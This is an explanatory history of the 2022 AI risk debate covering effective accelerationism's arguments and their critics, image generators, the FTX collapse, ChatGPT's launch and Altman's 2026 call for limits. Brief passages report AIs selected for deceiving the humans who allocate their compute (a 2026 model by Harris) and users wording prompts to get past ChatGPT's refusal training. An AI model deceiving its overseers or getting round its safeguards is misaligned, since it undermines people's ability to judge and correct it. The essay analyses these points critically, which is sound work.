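Verdon later admitted that his announcement on Twitter was a bit of a "shitpost". Several people swore in their replies and asked what e/acc was. The political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become "just a buzzword", and Timnit Gebru called its supporters "absolutely bonkers". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes these reactions without dating them, so some may be from 2023.

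The e/acc movement was tiny in 2022, and most people who followed the AI risk debate that year could easily have missed it. A joke about an e/acc flag posted that June had just over 200 likes ten months later, and two posts from mid-October had about 170 and 200 likes after six months.

### The argument of July 2022

On 10 July Verdon and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of short points that they described as quickly put together. It begins with physics. The physicist Jeremy England had argued that matter that receives a steady supply of energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun, tends towards arrangements that are good at absorbing this energy and giving it off as heat. He called this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord took this to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy.

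They treated life as one case of this, because organisms use energy to make more organisms that do the same. Intelligence is a faster case, since an animal that notices patterns can find new resources within its own lifetime. They described companies and states as "meta-organisms" made up of many agents, and called capitalism intelligent because markets move resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole.

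In their notes, Verdon and bayeslord also said that governments should let the market find uses for a new technology like AI instead of holding it back. They thought that regulators work from simple models of a society too complicated to predict, that information gets distorted on its way up to them, and that if the people at the top are corrupt, everything below suffers. They also thought that regulators tend to make the things they control more alike, because this makes them easier to control, and that competition between many different companies would adapt better.

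The e/acc writers did not insist that the future be human. They wrote that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and compared attachment to the human form to the old belief that the Sun goes round the Earth. Verdon expected intelligence to need materials other than flesh to spread to the stars, where most of the energy is. In their view, speeding this up meant following the "will of the universe".

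The case for markets doesn't depend on the physics, and neither of them requires anyone to welcome the replacement of humans.

### Fisher's theorem

The notes support competition with a theorem that the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Fitness here means growth rate, and variance measures how widely the growth rates in a population are spread. In its simplest form the theorem is:

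rate of change of mean fitness = variance in fitness

Suppose two types of company start with equal shares of a market. One type grows at rate 1 and the other at rate 3, so the mean growth rate is 2. Each rate is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1, and the mean therefore begins to rise at a rate of 1.

| Time | Share held by the faster type | Mean growth rate | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
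| 0 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 2.76 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.96 | 0.07 |

If every company had grown at rate 2, the variance would have been zero and the mean would not have changed. So far the theorem supports e/acc, because selection can't improve a population whose members are all the same.

But selection also uses up the variety that e/acc values. By time 2 the mean is rising at only 0.07, and Krug (2018) points out in *Population Genetics and Evolution* that selection ends once the fittest type has taken over. Anyone who wants the process to continue needs a supply of new types and a way to stop the winner from shutting them out. The freedom to experiment that Verdon and bayeslord asked for would help supply new types, but breaking up a monopoly usually takes a government.

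The simple form also holds only in special cases, such as when each type's growth rate is constant. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (Baez, 2021) shows that when growth rates depend on who else is in the population, the variance gives only part of the change in the mean. For example, fishing fleets with large nets could outgrow their rivals while emptying the sea. Large nets would keep spreading, but average growth would fall because there would be fewer fish for everybody. Baez concludes that variance causes change, though not necessarily progress.

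Even when mean fitness rises, this only means that the things which spread fastest have spread, and a virus can be extremely fit. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AIs that design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Fitness need not rise in this model, because an AI may design successors that are worse than itself. It does approach the highest reachable level if fitness has a ceiling and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of exact copies. But if people hand out computing power according to their own impressions, and an AI can gain resources by fooling them as well as by being capable, selection favours both capability and deception. Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead, which would at least remove the human judges an AI could fool.

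### What the physics supports

England started from a known relation between an event and the same event run backwards:

P(forwards) ÷ P(backwards) = exp(Q ÷ kT)

Q is the heat the event releases into its surroundings, T is their temperature and k is a constant of nature. An event that releases 10kT of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reversal. Billiard balls roll to a stop as friction warms the cloth. For the balls to start moving again by themselves, the atoms in the cloth would have to return that heat by pushing them in just the right directions. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), which England co-wrote, argued that matter under a changing outside force should therefore tend to pass through organised states that absorb and release energy unusually well, even if nothing in the system could copy itself.

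The formula compares a path only with its reversal. *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls dissipative adaptation "still somewhat controversial" and notes that a path can be much more likely than its reversal without being more likely than other paths from the same starting point. E/acc makes a claim about which future the universe favours, so it needs the comparison with other paths.

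*Statistical Physics of Adaptation* also compares different outcomes, but the heat given off is only one of several terms in the result. Others include how close each outcome is to equilibrium and how hard it is to reach. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but argues that nobody can calculate these other terms for something as complicated as a planet. Sunlight turns into heat whether it falls on a forest or on bare ground. Mercury receives roughly as much total sunlight as the Earth and has no life. The derivation also assumes an outside source of energy, and the universe as a whole has no known outside source. If the aim were simply to produce entropy, throwing everything into a black hole would work far better than building a civilisation.

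Better physics would not show that people should speed AI up either. One reader replied to Verdon and bayeslord with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil. The LessWrong essay adds that someone thrown out of an aeroplane can't choose whether to obey gravity. If people can choose to slow AI down, any push from the universe towards faster AI can't be very strong, and accelerationists need another reason to want people to speed it up.

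The argument from human welfare is a much better case for speeding AI up than the one from thermodynamics. In a 2023 audio room, a speaker called anton said that most people in history had lived in misery, with starvation and death in childbirth, and that technology had changed this. Andreessen added that slow progress deprives people of enormous gains in welfare, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over who gets what. But this argument rests on technology being good for people, so anyone who accepts it should also care a great deal about the chance that AI will kill people.

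### Would the winners need people?

Verdon and bayeslord wrote that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage to conscious ones, so they did not expect competition to fill the universe with unfeeling machines. They gave no evidence for this, and as the dispute over LaMDA showed, nobody has a reliable way to tell the two apart. Even if they were right, a conscious AI might have no interest in keeping humans alive.

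In *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* in December 2023, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that he believed Verdon would accept the end of humanity for the sake of growth. He added that surveys suggested only about 15 percent of people with "e/acc" in their Twitter profiles shared this view. Yudkowsky suspected that he and Verdon mostly agreed about what would happen and disagreed only about whether it would be terrible.

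A reader's friend thought the charge unfair. The friend said Verdon expects markets to keep AI cooperating with people, because killing everybody would destroy an enormous amount of value, and called this "alignment by default". Verdon argued something similar in 2024, saying that large companies are already smarter than any individual and that economic exchange keeps them in line. But companies are made of people and need customers. An AI that could do all the work itself might gain little by trading with anyone, so the comparison is weakest for the kind of AI that worries Yudkowsky.

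The founders also denied opposing safety work itself. Bayeslord wrote that they considered "reliability engineering" valuable and wanted only "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

### Who would hold the brake?

E/acc is more convincing when it asks who would slow AI down and how those people would know what they were doing. Bayeslord thought it was hubris to think anyone could write rules to steer a civilisation over thousands or millions of years, though he allowed that planning for tomorrow or next week might be possible. That concession matters because requiring a model to be tested before release is closer to planning for next week than for the next million years. The difficulty of prediction is also a problem for accelerationists, who are confident that an unplanned process will turn out well.

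Verdon said that during COVID-19, American states tried different policies and could learn from one another, whereas China made one bet for the whole country. He accepted that more variance brings bigger failures as well as bigger successes. This is worthwhile when the failures are local, as when a company goes bankrupt, but Yudkowsky's argument is about a failure that nobody survives. If ten developers each independently had a 10 percent chance of causing one, the chance that none did would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. Variety would then add to the danger. Whether it helps depends mainly on whether people can survive the first serious mistake, which is also the issue in the dispute over the "first critical try".

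The founders were also afraid of whoever might take control in the name of safety. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had alarmed Bayeslord, who loosely paraphrased it as recommending worldwide surveillance, predictive policing and a world government. He worried that people with such ideas were gaining money and influence. By 2024 Verdon had a fuller version of this argument, which was that a government or a few companies with a monopoly on powerful AI could use it to manipulate everybody else and so keep their power. He therefore wanted people to have AI of their own, and opposed making them register their GPUs "like it's a gun". He said supporters of central control never had an answer when asked who would keep the controllers in check.

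This is a serious objection to the "pivotal act", in which whoever gets AGI first uses it to stop everyone else from building it. Even if the AGI did exactly what its owners wanted, the rest of the world would still have to trust the owners. But faster competition would not obviously fix this, because a race can also end with one company far ahead, and Fisher's theorem is no reason to expect otherwise.

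### After 2022

E/acc became prominent in 2023, after ChatGPT had brought many more people into the argument. Andreessen and Tan put "e/acc" in their profiles, and that October Andreessen published a manifesto with much the same message. By December, when Forbes named Verdon, his account had 67,100 followers, according to Studio Dirt. Fortune (2023) described him as the founder of Extropic, a start-up that makes AI hardware. Verdon has said he wrote the July notes around the time he was founding the company, so he also had a financial stake in the argument.

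The wider audience brought new critics. The technology writer Molly White argued in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* that e/acc and effective altruism both assume AGI is imminent, and so distract people from harms such as algorithmic bias and the erosion of artists' rights. Gebru had made the same complaint about the LaMDA story. White also thought e/acc used thermodynamics to impress technologists, who trust things that sound scientific. Ezra Klein of the New York Times, quoted in Fortune, worried that the movement's contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth.

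In December 2023 the writer Alexey Guzey predicted that effective accelerationism (e/acc) would be gone by the end of 2024. It lasted longer than that, at least as a slogan. After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, several technology executives welcomed the prospect of lighter regulation, and Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, invoked e/acc by name.

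## How image generators, the FTX collapse and ChatGPT changed the debate

For most of 2022, the people arguing about AI risk on Twitter were researchers, forum writers and a few pseudonymous accounts. Image generators brought in artists, who had their own grievance. In November, the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX deprived AI safety of a large donor and embarrassed effective altruism. Less than three weeks later, ChatGPT gave the public a language model to test.

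### Image generators and the artists

On 6 April, OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which produced pictures from written descriptions. OpenAI ran the system on its own computers and admitted people gradually from a waiting list, so it could refuse a request or close an account. The waiting list affected the words people used on Twitter. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception*, collected 6.9 million tweets about AI tools in 14 languages and found that "invite" was one of the words most typical of the period before ChatGPT.

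The start-up Stability AI took the opposite approach when it released Stable Diffusion on 22 August. It published the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so anyone with a good enough graphics card could run the model at home. Users soon made their own versions, and the names of several, including one for anime called Waifu Diffusion, appear in the same list of typical words.

Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI, defended open release by saying he trusted users more than an unelected central authority. The founders of e/acc distrusted central control for similar reasons. But a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and users can remove its safety filter. For *TWIGMA*, Chen and Zou (2023) gathered about 800,000 AI-generated images from Twitter. Among the images that looked least like human-made ones, many of the most popular were anime-style pictures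 that they classed as not safe for work.

People can survive harms of that kind, so Stable Diffusion is weak evidence about what would happen if a company released a model that could overpower its users. It is better evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that one developer's caution achieves little when others can catch up. Less than five months after OpenAI announced an image generator with restricted access, a competitor gave a similar one away.

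Artists objected mainly that developers had trained these models on enormous collections of pictures from the web without asking the people who made them. Users could then train Stable Diffusion further on a particular artist's pictures to imitate that artist's style, as Chen and Zou describe. In mid-December, artists filled the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site, with copies of an image opposing AI-generated pictures.

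Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023), in *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, compared attitudes to AI tools across 30 occupations. They used 3.07 million English tweets about the tools, posted between January 2019 and March 2023, and inferred users' occupations from their profiles. A program scored each tweet from −1 to 1, taking the probability that it was positive minus the probability that it was negative. People in most occupations were more positive about AI tools than in their ordinary tweets. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, mainly because of copyright. One tweet told the makers of a drawing program that Stable Diffusion used datasets "based on art theft".

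AI ethics researchers now had allies in artists whose income was at stake. But the artists' complaint didn't depend on whether AGI was possible, so they had no particular reason to join the argument about extinction.

### What FTX paid for

FTX was an exchange where customers bought, sold and stored cryptocurrencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had a fortune once estimated at more than $22 billion. He often said he went into finance because of "earning to give", the idea in effective altruism that some people can do the most good by taking a well-paid job and donating the money. Kahn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity*, reported that the FTX Future Fund, one of his charities, opened in February and planned to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year.

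At the end of June, the fund's staff reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). Artificial intelligence received 76 of these, worth $20 million, or about 15 percent of the money. Effective altruism received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. By 1 September the total had reached $160 million.

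Much of the AI money went out in small amounts. The fund had given more than 100 people their own grant budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars, and usually approved the grants they suggested within 72 hours. These people made 60 of the 76 AI grants. The fund's grants included $1.5 million for research on alignment theory at Cornell University, up to $490,000 for a summer course in AI safety for as many as 100 students, and more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mostly for AI safety. The collapse therefore threatened many people early in their careers as well as established organisations.

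FTX collapsed within days of a tweet by the head of Binance, a rival exchange. On 6 November he announced that his company would sell its holdings of FTX's own token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their deposits to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

The Future Fund's team resigned on Thursday 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. According to Reynolds's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), the journalist Teddy Schleifer posted their letter on Twitter. The team had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that had paid for the grants, and expected the fund to break many of its promises. Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants* (2022) noted that philosophy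 projects, mainly on AI, effective altruism and humanity's long-term prospects, were also at risk.

William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism, was among those who resigned. He had tried to interest Elon Musk in buying Twitter together with Bankman-Fried. In a Twitter thread on 11 November, he described his "utter rage" at Bankman-Fried and his "self-hatred for falling for this deception". He said that anybody who had committed fraud had abandoned the movement's principles, and cited earlier passages in which he and another co-founder, Toby Ord, warned against doing harm for the sake of a greater good. Kahn pointed out that those passages objected to such harm partly because it would bring bad publicity. This is a weaker objection than saying that fraud is wrong, because it doesn't apply to a fraud that nobody will discover.

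Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and another major donor to the same causes, tweeted that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's behaviour or provided a "convenient rationalization" for it, and that either was bad.

### Did the fraud discredit AI safety?

That month the economist Tyler Cowen wrote on his blog that hardly anyone at the Future Fund had noticed the danger to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. He therefore doubted that they could predict dangers to humanity, which are more complicated and further away.

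The usual reply, that a donor's fraud has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, is right about the arguments themselves. Yudkowsky's claim that developers must succeed on the "first critical try" does not depend on anyone's judgment of crypto exchanges, and Christiano's objections to it are no stronger or weaker than they were in June. Professional investors with their own money at stake had also missed the fraud. It is also odd to infer that people must be exaggerating one disaster because they failed to foresee another. If anything, that failure might suggest they were not suspicious enough.

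The reply is weaker for the many people who could not judge the technical arguments and had relied on the judgement of those making them, because they had a reason to trust that judgement less. Kerry Vaughan, who had left the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019 and broken with the movement, made the more specific criticism on Twitter that MacAskill had earlier courted Ben Delo, a co-founder of another crypto exchange. American prosecutors charged Delo in 2020, and he pleaded guilty in 2022 to failing to maintain controls against money laundering. If Vaughan was right, the movement's leaders had already had a warning about this kind of donor.

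Timnit Gebru made a different objection in Wired on 30 November, the day ChatGPT came out. She argued that money from people such as Bankman-Fried had steered AI research towards a harmful agenda in the name of saving humanity. Money affects how many people work on a question and who gets heard, though it doesn't make their arguments false. The $20 million in grants had this kind of influence, and most of it had gone out in about four months.

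There is no good evidence that e/acc gained from the FTX scandal. It rose in 2023, after both the FTX collapse and the release of ChatGPT, so we can't separate their effects by timing.

### The launch of ChatGPT

Altman announced ChatGPT in a few lines on Twitter on 30 November. The same day, he predicted three stages of AI: assistants that talk with people, then tools that carry out tasks for them, then systems that discover new knowledge (凤凰网, *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车*, 2026, in Chinese). On 5 December he tweeted that ChatGPT had passed a million users. *I think this is the most disruptive technology* (Haque, Dharmadasa and colleagues, 2022) compared these five days with about 75 for Instagram and 300 for Facebook.

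OpenAI had offered GPT-3 since June 2020. ChatGPT was a descendant of it, trained with human feedback, but the two got very different amounts of attention. The table divides Miyazaki and colleagues' tweet counts for each tool by the number of days it had been out. The counts exclude bots and tweets from before each tool's release.

| Tool | Release | Tweets to 26 March 2023 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
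| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 237,190 | about 230 |
| Midjourney (images) | 21 March 2022 | 350,419 | about 940 |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | 22 August 2022 | 230,264 | about 1,060 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | 1,751,065 | about 15,000 |

The most likely explanation is that ChatGPT was much easier to use. It was free and had no waiting list. GPT-3 users often had to write the beginning of a text so that the model would continue it usefully, whereas ChatGPT users could ask a question and then a follow-up, because the program kept track of the conversation. Training on human feedback had made its answers more helpful. It could also do many different things, so programmers and teachers could both find a use for it on the first day.

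ChatGPT was also easy to show to other people. A screenshot showed the question and the answer, and anyone who doubted it could try the same question. With LaMDA, the public had only Lemoine's edited transcript and the accounts of the few outsiders Google had given access. Miyazaki and colleagues extracted 93,623 prompts from ChatGPT screenshots on Twitter. The largest groups included questions about COVID-19 vaccines and requests for rap lyrics and translations. In another group, users asked ChatGPT about itself, for instance whether it or any other language model understood what it said.

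### The first weeks

On 3 December Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and now owned Twitter, tweeted that ChatGPT was "scary good" and that "dangerously strong AI" was not far off. Altman agreed, if "dangerously strong" meant something like a huge cybersecurity risk. He added that real AGI might arrive within a decade and that people should take the risk of it extremely seriously. A week later he warned users that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but good enough at some things to give "a misleading impression of greatness", and that nobody should rely on it for anything important.

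These statements are compatible, because Musk was talking about where the technology was going, while Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was warning about the product people had. But readers who saw only one of the tweets could form very different ideas of what Altman believed, depending on which one they saw.

Complaints about existing harms came just as fast. Steven Piantadosi, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, asked ChatGPT to write a program that judged whether someone was a good scientist based on race and gender. The program approved only white men. Piantadosi concluded that OpenAI had not come close to solving bias and that simple tricks could bypass its filters. Altman asked him to press the thumbs-down button on such answers to help OpenAI improve.

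OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, but users quickly found wordings that got around this training. That fits Yudkowsky's warning that such training may only patch the cases its designers thought of. It fits equally well with his critics' view that developers find and fix faults in weak systems, since users complained about the failures and did no great damage.

Many people also complained that ChatGPT made things up. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, temporarily banned answers written by ChatGPT because so many were wrong. People who already thought of language models as "stochastic parrots" could cite these mistakes as evidence, but programmers who had just watched ChatGPT write working code in seconds found the description hard to believe.

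### What researchers measured

Haque and colleagues studied the earliest reactions by collecting English tweets containing "ChatGPT" from 5 to 7 December, keeping 10,732 after removing duplicates. A program sorted these into nine topics. The researchers then labelled 100 tweets from each topic by hand, with two people checking every sample.

| Topic | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
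| Entertainment and creativity | 92% | not given | not given |
| Software development | 81% | not given | 6% |
| Chatbot intelligence | 78% | 2% | 20% |
| Future careers | 75% | 9% | 16% |
| Education | 52% | 16% | 32% |
| Testing it with questions | 38% | 40% | 22% |

None of the nine topics was human extinction or loss of control over AI. The closest was "chatbot intelligence", where people worried about terrorism, hacking and unemployment.

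A larger study found a less enthusiastic response. For their paper *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gathered 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT, in 61 languages, from the launch to 9 February 2023. Their program classed 30 percent as positive, 52 percent as neutral and 18 percent as negative. Much of the difference from the earlier study probably comes from the method. Haque and colleagues called a tweet neutral only if it was mixed or ambiguous, whereas a program can also class plain news as neutral. Leiter and colleagues checked 40 labels by hand and found nine wrong, mostly because the program had confused neutral tweets with positive or negative ones.

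They also looked for emotions and found joy in 17.6 percent of tweets, surprise in 9.8 percent, and anger, sadness, fear or disgust in only 2.7 percent combined. The researchers read 20 of the tweets labeled "fear", and 18 of them did express fear about ChatGPT. Nine called it scary because it was so capable, one said Google should be scared, and the other eight raised concerns such as false information, lost jobs and unethical use.

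Miyazaki and colleagues used a random sample of Twitter to count how many users posted the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence each week. The number stayed roughly level until about December 2022 and then rose rapidly, as did Google searches for AI. If this is a fair measure, ChatGPT brought a lasting rise in how many people talked about AI, which the LaMDA story, "AGI Ruin" and the image generators had not done.

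These hashtags may not be an entirely fair measure, because people arguing about extinction rarely used them, while marketers used them constantly. After ChatGPT's launch, "memecoins" and "binance" were among the words that became more typical of these tweets. Cryptocurrency was the only topic whose sentiment changed sharply, as promoters attached themselves to the excitement about AI within weeks of the FTX bankruptcy.

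ChatGPT also brought in less enthusiastic people. In the 14-language study, ChatGPT appeared in 4.4 million of the 6.9 million tweets, although it had existed for only the last five months of the almost three years covered. Tweets about image tools had the highest sentiment scores in 12 of the languages, while tweets about chat tools were more positive than everyday tweets only in English and French. Murayama and colleagues suggest that image generators had mostly attracted enthusiasts, while ChatGPT also reached people who were anxious about their jobs. Average sentiment can therefore fall because different people have started posting, even if nobody has changed their mind.

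Partly for the same reason, these scores are almost useless for measuring belief in AI risk. Somebody can enjoy ChatGPT's poems and still think a much stronger successor would kill everyone. A user who complains that it gets chemistry wrong counts as negative, but may well be less worried about superhuman AI than before. To learn whether ChatGPT made people more afraid of extinction, researchers would have had to survey the same people before and after they used it.

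### Altman's call for limits, four years later

On 30 November 2026, ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, Altman called the original a "bumbling preview" and said he looked forward to the next four years with more reservations than before. "We need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people," he wrote on X, as quoted in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. He thought the limits could rise as safety measures improved and people became more capable.

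OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, published that day, still described building smarter AI as imperative. According to Kanchwala's summary in *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), the company wanted all leading laboratories to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. Shared standards would keep more cautious laboratories from falling behind. OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, which had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

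Besides asking for better alignment, the essay warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. But Altman still disagreed with Yudkowsky about the remedy. OpenAI was proposing common rules under which all the large companies would keep building, and Yudkowsky had expected that kind of agreement only to delay disaster.

Altman reposted his three predictions from launch day. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, he added that he did not know how to write such a list for the next four years.
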